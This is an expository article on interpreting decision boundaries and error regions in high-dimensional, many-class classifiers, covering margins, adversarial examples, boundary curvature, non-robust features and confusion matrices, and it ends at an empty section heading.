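# Interpretability of decision boundaries in high-dimensional, many-class classifiers

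## Decision boundaries and regions of error

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. The input might be a photograph and the classes a thousand kinds of object, or the input might be a hospital record and the classes "likely to return within a month" and "unlikely to". The classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and it errs wherever its regions differ from the true ones. The interpretability of its decision boundaries is how well a person can know where those regions lie, and in particular where the errors lie. A sketch on paper often shows this for two input numbers and two classes, but nobody can sketch the regions of an image classifier, which may take thousands of numbers and choose among hundreds of classes.

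### Scores, logits and boundaries

Nearly all classifiers in current use work by scoring. With K classes, the classifier computes K numbers from an input $u$, written $s_1(u), \dots, s_K(u)$, and returns the class whose number is highest. In a neural network these raw scores have the name *logits*. A last step called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(u) = \frac{e^{s_i(u)}}{\sum_m e^{s_m(u)}}$$

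In softmax, every class shares the same denominator and the exponential function is increasing, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the chosen class, as Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) point out in *Dynamics to decision*.

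The *decision region* of a class is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. *Decision Boundaries*, a Princeton University course page, gives this basic definition and mentions that a region can consist of several pieces that do not touch.

Between the regions of classes i and j runs a boundary, the set of inputs where the two logits are equal:

$$B_{ij} = \{u : s_i(u) = s_j(u)\}$$

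Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define it this way, and *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same formula for probabilities. With three or more classes, the formula includes too many inputs, because two classes can tie for second place while another wins. Panahi and colleagues therefore count a tie only if no other class scores higher, and so do Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*. The *decision boundary* of the whole classifier is the set of all inputs where classes tie for the highest score.

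The classifier's output exactly on the boundary is a matter of convention; *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) uses a random draw from the tied classes. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the boundary without scores, as the set of points where an arbitrarily small change of input can switch the class. This definition usually gives the same points as the one based on tied scores. The two differ if, for example, two logits stay equal across a whole patch and a fixed rule breaks the tie. The whole patch is then boundary under the score-based definition, but only its edge can be boundary under the score-free one.

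The *margin* of an input is the gap between its highest logit and the next highest, so it shrinks to zero at the boundary. For an input whose true class $t$ is available, researchers often use a signed version, which *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) gives as

$$s_t(u) - \max_{i \neq t} s_i(u).$$

A positive signed margin means the classifier is right, and a negative one means it is wrong. *MMA Training* (2018) reverses the sign and counts a tie as an error. Some training methods require more than a positive margin. The linear classifiers in *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) treat an example as a mistake until the signed margin passes a threshold, which can be a fixed amount or a fraction of the true class's score.

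"Margin" also commonly means the shortest distance from an input to the boundary. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, complains that the literature often uses the word for both this distance and the gap in scores, so "distance to the boundary" is a safer name for the former. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the gap ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary. The gap is also easy to compute, whereas Mouton describes measuring the distance exactly in a deep network as intractable.

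### Three classes in a plane

Suppose a model takes a point (x, y) as input and gives classes A, B and C the scores x, y and 1 − x − y. A and B tie on the line x = y. A and C tie where x = 1 − x − y, or 2x + y = 1, and B and C tie on x + 2y = 1. All three lines meet at (1/3, 1/3), where every class scores 1/3.

Only half of each line where two classes tie is a decision boundary. At (0.2, 0.2), A and B tie at 0.2, but C scores 0.6, so the model predicts C on both sides of the line x = y. Beyond (1/3, 1/3), the same line separates A, below it, from B, above it. The region to the lower left belongs to C.

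Now suppose that the true class is the one with the largest of x, y and 1.2 − x − y. The true regions meet at (0.4, 0.4), and C's true region is larger than the one the model gives it. Model and truth rank A against B in the same way, so they can disagree only about whether C wins. In the model C stops winning once max(x, y) exceeds 1 − x − y. In truth C goes on winning until max(x, y) exceeds 1.2 − x − y. Ties aside, the model is therefore wrong exactly where

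$$1 - x - y < \max(x, y) < 1.2 - x - y.$$

This set is a bent strip. Where x > y, it is the band between the parallel lines 2x + y = 1 and 2x + y = 1.2, about 0.09 wide, and its mirror image lies above the diagonal. The edge nearer the origin is the model's boundary, and the other edge is the true boundary. If inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit square, 11/150 of them fall in the strip, so the model is right about 93% of the time.

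One piece of the model's boundary, the segment of the line x = y between (1/3, 1/3) and (0.4, 0.4), runs through the interior of the strip rather than along its edge. Crossing this segment changes the prediction from one wrong class to another, which cannot happen with only two classes.

If the model stays the same but C's true score changes to 0.8 − x − y, the errors move to the other side of the model's boundary, where the model predicts C but the true class is A or B.

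| Input | Model's scores for A, B, C | Model's class | True class if C's true score is 1.2 − x − y | True class if C's true score is 0.8 − x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | C | C | C |
| (0.4, 0.1) | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | C | C | A (model wrong) |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | A | C (model wrong) | A |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | A | A | A |

The inputs (0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1) have the same margin, 0.1, and which of them the model gets wrong depends on their true classes. The signed margin would identify the errors, but computing it requires the true class. A person could therefore know the model's boundary to any precision and still not know on which side of it the errors fall, or whether there are any.

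### The error region

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn when to overrule a classifier, and they needed a name for what those people have to learn. They called it the error boundary. For a model h it is a function

$$f : (x, h(x)) \to \{T, F\},$$

where x stands for the whole input and the value is T if the model's output h(x) is correct and F if it is not. They warn readers not to confuse it with the decision boundary. Their own term rather invites the confusion, since a boundary sounds like an edge, and what the function marks out is the whole strip. *Error region* is a better name for the set of inputs with the value F.

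The definition assumes that every input has one true class. Often it does not: two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Panahi and colleagues work out a clean case, with two equally common classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds of the same spread σ, their centres a distance d apart. At distance r from the line midway between the centres (in higher dimensions, a flat surface), the less likely class still has probability

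$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha r}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{d}{\sigma^2}.$$

The best possible classifier puts its boundary exactly on the midline, and it still errs half the time there and less and less often farther out. In such a task, each point has an error rate, so a region of error with sharp edges is an idealisation. It is still useful, and it is nearly accurate for tasks like naming the object in a clear photograph.

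Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, extend the lesson of the three-class example to explanations. They distinguish the true assignment of classes, the model's assignment, and the error, which is the set of inputs where the two differ. They prove that if a person already sees the model's output for an input, an explanation computed from the model alone cannot improve that person's knowledge of whether the output is wrong, unless the person has some knowledge of the task. Their example is an alien who sorts news articles without understanding any human language. The alien can learn from a highlight on the word "basketball" that the model links this string to sports, but not whether the link is right.

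The condition about the person's knowledge matters because people are seldom in the alien's position. Someone who can see that a picture shows a cat needs no explanation to know that the label "dog" is wrong. A developer who knows the right answers can combine that knowledge with an explanation of the model to work out where it will fail. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason explanations are useful in debugging. When people do not know the answers themselves, as in predicting who will reoffend, they have much less knowledge to combine with an explanation.

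In both versions of the example, every error lies within 0.09 of the model's boundary. The boundary therefore helps locate the errors, but only because of a fact about the truth, which in each version is a small shift of the model. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that also relies on an assumption about the truth. The method picks a confidence threshold on labelled data so that the share of inputs below it matches the model's error rate. It then estimates the error rate on new, unlabelled data as the share below the same threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The paper also proves that no method of this kind can work for every change in the data. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new inputs is identifiable only if one's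 assumptions already fix how the true classes depend on those inputs.

The proof includes a small example similar to the table above. The inputs form two bell-shaped clusters, one per class, and the new data mix the clusters in different proportions. Either each input may have kept its old probability of belonging to each class, or each class may have kept its old distribution of inputs. The unlabelled data look identical in both cases, but the error rates differ.

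### Describing a region, predicting an output, predicting an error

Understanding a classifier can mean having any of three abilities, and interpretability studies do not always distinguish them.

Describing a region in words, predicting the model's output on a new input, and predicting whether that output is wrong are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. In the example, an exact description of class C's region is "neither 2x + y nor x + 2y exceeds 1", and a rough one is "both numbers are small". Predicting the output means naming class A for (0.5, 0.1) before the model has run. Predicting whether that output is wrong also requires knowing the true class at (0.5, 0.1). The word "prediction" adds to the confusion because in machine learning it normally means the model's own output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this from a forecast about how the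 model will behave, which can itself turn out false.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who has used a spam filter for years may predict its output well but be unable to state any rule. A user who has noticed that an image classifier fails on night photographs can expect a wrong label without knowing which one.

Information that helps people predict a model's outputs can, surprisingly, make them worse at correcting its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people online to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model predicted prices rather than classes, but the distinction between predicting outputs and spotting errors carries over. Participants saw a model with either two or eight features, and either saw its coefficients or saw only its outputs.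 In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at predicting its outputs. Participants also priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Those who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A replication with 750 people and lower prices had the same result. In a later experiment, the difference nearly disappeared among participants who also read a note that the apartment was unusual, so too much detail had probably distracted people from the odd floor plan.

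Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that measured people's understanding of models and found that every measure concerned the true classes, the model's classes or the model's errors. Asking participants to guess an output, or to say which feature matters most, tests their knowledge of the model. Checking whether they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong tests their knowledge of its errors. A good result on the first kind of test is weak evidence that participants know the model's errors.

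### What counts as a dimension

A dimension is one of the numbers that make up an input. The example had two dimensions. In a table, each column that describes a case is a dimension, so the apartments in the price experiments had eight, including square footage and distance from the subway. Bansal and colleagues also measure a task's dimensionality by counting features.

For an image, the dimensions are the brightness values of its pixels. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue, so even a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail has 3,072. The image is a single point in a space with 3,072 axes, and changing one pixel slightly moves the point a little along up to three of them.

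The simplest way to represent text as numbers is the bag of words, which O'Connor (2024) teaches in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* as the input to a linear classifier. Each word in the vocabulary is a dimension, its value is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and word order is ignored. Language models keep the order by reading text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Liang and colleagues give the example of a Qwen-3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a maximum sequence length of 32,768. Each position holds one token from the vocabulary, and there is no text halfway between two tokens, so a boundary can pass between texts without any text lying exactly on it.

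People do not perceive inputs along these axes. Someone looking at a thumbnail sees a dog on grass, not 3,072 brightness values. Bansal and colleagues allow for this by defining a person's picture of the error region over the features available to that person, which may differ from the model's. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips medication when this is not in the record, while the model may have test results that the doctor has not read. An error region that is simple in the person's terms, such as "dogs on grass", can have a very complicated shape in pixel space, and one that is simple in pixel space may not correspond to anything a person would notice.

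## The shape of boundaries in high-dimensional inputs

In a plane, almost any disturbance can move an input across a nearby boundary. The point (0.4, 0.1) in the three-class example lies about 0.045 from the line where the model switches from C to A, and half of all random lines through the point meet that boundary within 0.063. But in image classifiers, many images lie extremely close to a boundary, and random noise a hundred times larger than that distance often leaves the predicted class unchanged. This happens because images have many more dimensions, and a linear classifier is enough to show the effect.

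### Random steps and shortest steps

A linear classifier computes every score as a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. The difference between the scores of two classes is therefore a weighted sum as well,

$$g(u) = s_i(u) - s_j(u) = w \cdot u + b,$$

and the boundary between them is the flat surface where g(u) = 0. The shortest route from an input to this surface runs along w, the list of weights read as a direction, and has length |g(u)| / ‖w‖. A step at right angles to w leaves g exactly as it was, however long the step is.

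In d dimensions, one direction lies along w and the other d − 1 are perpendicular to it. The squared components of a random step of length r add up to r². All directions are equally likely, so each squared component averages r²/d. The step therefore moves the input only about r/√d towards or away from the boundary.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, and √d is about 388. To change the class, a random step must be about 388 times as long as the shortest step that does so. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the shortest step has length 0.25. Spread evenly over the image, that step changes each brightness value by about 0.0006, well below the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. The random step has length 97 and changes a typical value by 0.25, which covers the image in heavy noise.

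The figure of 388 is only a rough scale, and individual random directions vary widely around it. The component along w follows a bell curve centred on zero, so just under a third of random lines reach the boundary within 388 times the shortest distance, and half need more than 575 times. Someone who tests a classifier by adding noise could see it answer correctly every time and wrongly conclude that the boundary is far away.

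### Boundaries that bend

The boundaries of deep networks can bend, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the square-root rule still holds if the bending is slight. They also extended the rule to a search over all combinations of m random directions. The shortest step that changes the class in such a search is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest step overall. If m is one per cent of d, this factor is only 10, so even this limited choice of direction removes most of the protection that randomness gives.

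The result is more precise when m is large. For a two-class linear classifier with m of 250 or more, the factor lies within about 15% of √(d/m) with a probability of at least 70%. For a single random direction, the range at the same probability is 0.3 to 33 times √d.

Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature of a boundary between two classes with balls. At each point of the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and otherwise stays on one side. The curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the smallest of these balls, and a flat boundary has curvature zero. For a single random direction, the theorem requires R to be at least 5d times the distance from the input to the boundary. For the 224-by-224 image, that is more than 750,000 times the distance. The condition applies only to boundaries between pairs of classes that are near enough to the input to matter.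 It does not cover junctions such as the point (1/3, 1/3) in the earlier example, where three regions meet at sharp corners even though the model is linear.

The curvature of a whole boundary is hard to estimate, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule's predictions instead. They used four networks, two of them trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a standard list of 1,000 classes. For 1,000 inputs per network, they varied m from d/4 down to d/100. The measured factor averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. In plane cross-sections through a few randomly chosen images, the boundaries were also nearly straight except at junctions. The averages do not include single random directions, where the condition on curvature is strictest.

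### Nearby errors and errors under noise

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to find one. A program calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the class probabilities, then shifts the pixels slightly to lower the probability of the right class. It repeats this under a cap on how far any pixel may move. The distance from the original input to the adversarial example is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, because the search may have missed a closer one. Counterfactual explanations rely on a similar search.

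Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that such errors should surprise nobody who knows how the same classifier performs on noisy images. Take an image that the classifier gets right, and add random noise of standard deviation σ to every number in it. Suppose that the true class stays the same, that the boundary is flat, and that the classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

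$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23.

The number of dimensions, d, does not appear in this formula, but it affects the length of the noise, which is about σ√d. That length is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of an image from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. At the same error rate, the nearest error in three dimensions is farther away than a typical noisy copy, but in 3,072 dimensions it is more than twenty times closer.

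Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most test images, the nearest error they could find was at roughly the distance expected for a flat boundary, so they see no need to assume that the boundary has a strange shape. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". Given that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search across all classes found an error at 0.024, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur. With a thousand classes, the rate of errors towards one class under noise can be a poor predictor of the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

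A theorem from geometry supports part of the argument for error regions of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The errors are as far away as possible when the boundary is flat, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this best case. The theorem doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to an error, so for clean images the argument depends on the measurements.

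If the two kinds of error are linked, reducing one should reduce the other. For a CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, moved the nearest errors farther away and improved accuracy under noise. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, it moved the nearest errors farther away but did not improve accuracy under noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this result to a boundary that is far from flat. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, from 85.7% for the ordinary network to 55.3% for the adversarially trained one.

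### Fifty directions around an image

The distance from an image to the nearest error doesn't determine the shape of the boundary around the image. The error might lie in a thin spike of another class's region, or the boundary might be close to the image in many directions. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's shape around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which their networks classified correctly.

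For each image, they first searched for the shortest change that makes the network misclassify it. They then repeated the search, each time considering only changes at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. Brightness values had to stay between 0 and 1 so that every altered image remained valid. To explore between these directions, they also drew random combinations of them, 100 for each number of directions, and located the boundary along each combination.

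They compared ordinary with adversarial training in two network designs, the ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. Their accuracy figures for the ResNet-50 give the number of images, out of 100, that change class within a given distance:

| Length of the change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
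|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 numbers, alters each by about one level on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For the ordinary network, a change of this size in the tenth direction was enough to reach the decision boundary for 89 of the 100 images. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction, where the changes were still hard to see. For the adversarially trained network, the changes became noticeable at about the twentieth direction.

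The boundary was usually about as close between the 50 directions as along them, though for a few images it was much farther away between them. Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points that are valid images. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the random combinations had such a point.

These results count against two older ideas about adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that they are isolated points, and Yu and colleagues suggested in 2019 that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. An isolated point or a spike would be close in one direction, and a search at right angles to that direction would find nothing nearby. Imperfect searching cannot explain these results, because the network misclassifies every image found, and a better search could only have found the boundary closer.

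A flat boundary also cannot account for fifty near directions. A linear classifier with ten classes would have at most nine, because each class has only nine boundaries with other classes, and a step parallel to all nine never reaches any of them. The boundary must therefore bend or consist of many pieces. This is probably compatible with the success of the square-root rule, because only about an eighth of the length of a random step in 3,072 dimensions falls within a given set of 50 directions. The boundary's shape in those directions therefore has little effect on results for random noise.

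Measuring the bending takes more than one number. At a point on a curve, the curvature is one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier is a surface with 3,071 dimensions, and it has 3,071 such values, called principal curvatures. To compute them, Paiton and colleagues start from the difference between two logits, which is zero on the boundary. Near a boundary point, they write one input number as a function q of all the others, so that the surface becomes the graph of q. With ∇q for the slopes of q, H for the matrix of its second derivatives and I for the identity matrix, the principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of

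$$S = -\frac{(I + \nabla q\,\nabla q^{\top})^{-1} H}{\sqrt{1 + \|\nabla q\|^2}}.$$

Restricting S to a few chosen directions gives the curvature within those directions. On spheres, where every principal curvature is one over the radius, the formula was exact up to rounding. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by 150 on average for a ten-dimensional sphere whose true curvature is 1. This error does not affect the 2016 theorem, which defines curvature using balls.

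The curvature measurements cover 50 of the images and ten directions for each. At every measured point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent more within the near directions than within random ones, and more between an image and its adversarial version than between two ordinary test images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the network's design or accuracy did.

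Adversarial training also changed which classes lie nearby. For eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50, the wrong labels around an image became more evenly spread over the other classes. Paiton and colleagues conclude that closeness in the network reflects similarity in meaning less well after this training. The effect is weak, because it held for six of the ten classes in the WideResNet-70 and the two designs changed in opposite directions for cats. The altered images seemed to make more sense after adversarial training. For example, ships that the network came to label as cars had acquired something like wheels.

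These results come from tiny images, ten classes, one training run per CIFAR-10 network and 50 directions out of 3,072. The WideResNet-70 gave similar results, but its curvature check used only ten images. On handwritten digits the distances were much larger, and for more than 95% of the images the search found fewer than 30 directions, probably because most of their pixels are already fully black or white. Nobody has yet made the same measurements on large photographs with a thousand classes, where more boundaries could lie close to each image.

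### Features that people cannot see

Most adversarial errors look absurd to a person, while ordinary test errors often look excusable. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared the two on an artificial visual task with a measurable distance to the true boundary. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary errors lay near the true boundary and were also hard for people, but adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. Restricting the adversarial search to images that the task itself could produce reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%, and the remaining ones resembled ordinary errors.

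On this evidence, someone predicting errors on ordinary inputs can ignore most of the nearby boundary. For photographs, however, nobody knows exactly which images could occur in the world, so we can't separate possible inputs from impossible ones in the same way.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason why networks react to changes that look meaningless. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the true class on average:

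$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(u)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after someone makes the most damaging small change to every input, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a network will learn non-robust ones too, and a small change to the image can then reverse them.

Ilyas and colleagues supported this claim with an experiment on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a class at random, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong; a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the original, unaltered test images, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for normal training. The small alterations therefore contained information that helped to classify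 real photographs.

A little visible information may have leaked into the altered images and helped the new network. A second version of the experiment answered this objection by using a fixed rule to choose each new label from the old one, so that all pictures of dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. Anything visible that the network learned would mislead it on the test images, but it still reached 43.7% accuracy.

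The result does not extend to every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built some that exploit no useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in the weights of one network.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on features people cannot see, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. The experiments leave a gap in this argument because they tested only networks. The claim that people cannot see the features is inferred from how small the alterations are.

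Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, report eight experiments in which they showed people odd images and asked most of them to guess what label a machine had given. The first used 48 patterns that a network had classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When participants chose between the network's label and a label from another image, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. With all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to a machine's mistakes.

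Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement. The 88% figure is the share of participants who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. With 48 labels to choose from, the average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance, and nobody matched it on as many as half. Much of the agreement came from a few images that do look like their labels, such as the one labelled "chain-link fence".

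In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues varied the wrong answers offered to participants. One image, which the network had labelled "volcano", contained a glowing orange curve. When the alternatives were random, participants chose the network's label for such images 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives were objects with the same visible feature, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Participants had evidently used colour and shape to rule out bad answers. This works with four unrelated labels, but in a list of a thousand, several will usually fit equally well. Dujmović and colleagues also generated their own images resembling television static, and for these, agreement was at chance.

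The reply is convincing about how well people can predict a label, but it doesn't refute the narrower finding that some odd images contain visible hints. Neither study used the kind of alteration that Ilyas and colleagues used, which spreads tiny changes over a whole natural photograph. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could decipher those changes.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested this kind of alteration. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph, at least one of which had been altered to push networks towards a particular class. No pixel changed by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255, and in some conditions by no more than 2. Participants had unlimited time to choose which version looked more like, say, a cat. Their choices matched the networks' classifications a few percentage points more often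 than chance, and the bias grew with the size of the alteration.

So people are somewhat sensitive to these features, and "incomprehensible", the word Ilyas and colleagues use, is a little too strong. But with such small changes, the bias appeared only when Veerabadran and colleagues gave people a choice that the obvious content of the photograph could not settle. A bias of a few points, averaged over hundreds of people, would not let any one of them predict what label a network will give a particular image.

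## What changes when there are many classes

A classifier with K classes has K(K − 1)/2 pairs of classes, and any pair may share a boundary. Ten classes form 45 pairs, whereas the 1,000 classes of ImageNet form 499,500. A language model that picks its next token from the Qwen-3 vocabulary is also a classifier, with about 11.5 billion pairs.

Two classes share a boundary only if they tie for the highest score somewhere, so there can be far fewer boundaries than pairs of classes. If each of K classes has one connected region in a plane, like countries on a map, at most 3K − 6 pairs can share a border. For 1,000 classes, that is 2,994 pairs, or 0.6% of the total. In three or more dimensions there is no such limit, because any number of regions can all border one another. We therefore cannot work out which classes meet in a trained network by counting alone.

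### Flat walls in the last layer

Most deep classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the input u into d numbers called features, written z = φ(u), and the last layer gives class i the score

$$s_i = w_i \cdot z + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ is a list of weights and $b_i$ a constant. The last layer is thus a linear classifier of the features, and any two classes tie on a flat surface. The region of class i consists of the points on its side of all K − 1 surfaces where it ties with another class. A region of this kind is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Measured in features, a thousand-class network therefore has at most a thousand cells, each in one piece and with flat walls.

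In pixel space, the region of class i contains every image that φ maps into the corresponding cell. This region can be curved or split into separate pieces, and part of a cell may correspond to no image at all. The curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured around CIFAR-10 images comes from φ. The last layer's weights determine the exact shape of each cell, but they aren't enough to determine which images fall into it.

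*On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Gao, 2018) presents a proof about where training places decision boundaries. If the training loss falls to zero, the direction of the last layer's weights converges to that of a support vector machine trained on the same features. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between its boundary and the nearest training examples. The proof applies a theorem about fixed inputs to features that are still changing during training, and the paper justifies this step only briefly. In the experiments, which mostly used two or three classes and only two features, the last layer's boundary nearly matched the support vector machine's.

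In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, Yao (2022) plotted the CIFAR-10 class "cat" against each of the other nine classes. A linear last layer always gives two classes a flat boundary in the full set of features, so the nearly straight boundaries of the finished network are less surprising than Yao suggests. Late in training, when the network classified 99.87% of the training images correctly, cats crowded the boundary with dogs. Many also lay near the boundaries with birds, deer, horses and frogs, but clear gaps separated cats from planes, cars and ships. Each plot considers only two classes, so it can't show whether the network would predict a third class in the region between them.

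Cats and dogs are also the pair that such networks confuse most often on test images. By the end of training, a wide gap separated even the cats and dogs in the training set, but accuracy on test cats was only about 87%. The gaps between classes in a finished network therefore poorly predict which classes it will confuse.

### Classes that cannot win

Some cells are empty because their class never has the highest score. Suppose we add a fourth class D, with a constant score of 0.3, to the three-class example where A, B and C score x, y and 1 − x − y. The other three scores add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/3, and D never wins. If D's score is 0.4 instead, D wins inside a small triangle with corners (0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4).

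The general rule is simplest without the constants $b_i$. If the weights of one class are a weighted average of other classes' weights, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the class never wins outright. With K classes and at least K − 1 features, this happens only by coincidence, and normally every ranking of the classes can occur. With fewer features, some rankings are always impossible. For example, four classes with two features and no constants can appear in only 12 of their 24 possible orders. Yao's network had 512 features for ten classes, more than the nine needed, but a translation model may have only 1,024 features for about 30,000 tokens, which makes some rankings of the tokens impossible.

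Demeter and colleagues reported in 2020 that small language models contain tokens that can never rank first. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) examines whether this also happens in models that people use. It tests every token in 7 language models and the relevant tokens in 143 translation models. The test program first sets z equal to the token's own weights, where the token's score tends to be high. If another token ranks first there, the program reflects z across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again, up to 2,500 times. If the token being tested still never ranks first, a slower method, linear programming, determines whether some z satisfies all the required inequalities at once.

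None of the language models, including BERT and GPT-2, had a token that could never rank first. Thirteen translation models did, all from one collection of 32. Most of these tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were word stems. Rare tokens were most likely to be affected. Grivas and colleagues conclude that most users don't need to worry about them. Their result applies to programs that always output the top-ranked token, since a program that samples from the probabilities can still produce a token that never ranks first.

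If a model can never predict a class, it misclassifies every input that belongs to that class, so this error region is easy to describe. Such classes are so rare that nearly all errors must have other causes.

### Tables of errors

The usual way to look for patterns in a classifier's errors is a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell contains the number of test inputs with that pair of classes, so correct predictions are on the diagonal and errors are everywhere else.

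A ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy on 50,000 test images makes 5,000 errors, an average of 56 for each of the 90 off-diagonal cells in its confusion matrix. ImageNet's validation set, which serves as its standard test, also has 50,000 images, but with 1,000 classes the matrix has 999,000 off-diagonal cells, and 5,000 errors can occupy at most about 0.5% of them.

An empty cell in the confusion matrix is also weak evidence that the model reliably distinguishes two classes. The validation set has 50 images of each class. A model that labels 1% of goblets as vases has about a 60% chance of making no such mistake on 50 goblets. The count for a pair of classes stands out only if the test set is large or the model confuses them very often.

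*Neo* (Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 20 people at Apple who use confusion matrices in their work. Seven of them look for patterns of error in the matrices to debug a model. The paper points out that this becomes harder as the model improves, because each correction moves an input onto the diagonal, which already dominates the colour scale. The program it describes, also called Neo, can drop the diagonal, mark empty cells differently from nearly empty ones, and rescale each row or column. The paper acknowledges that a flat matrix with more than about 100 classes remains hard to use.

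### Grouping the classes

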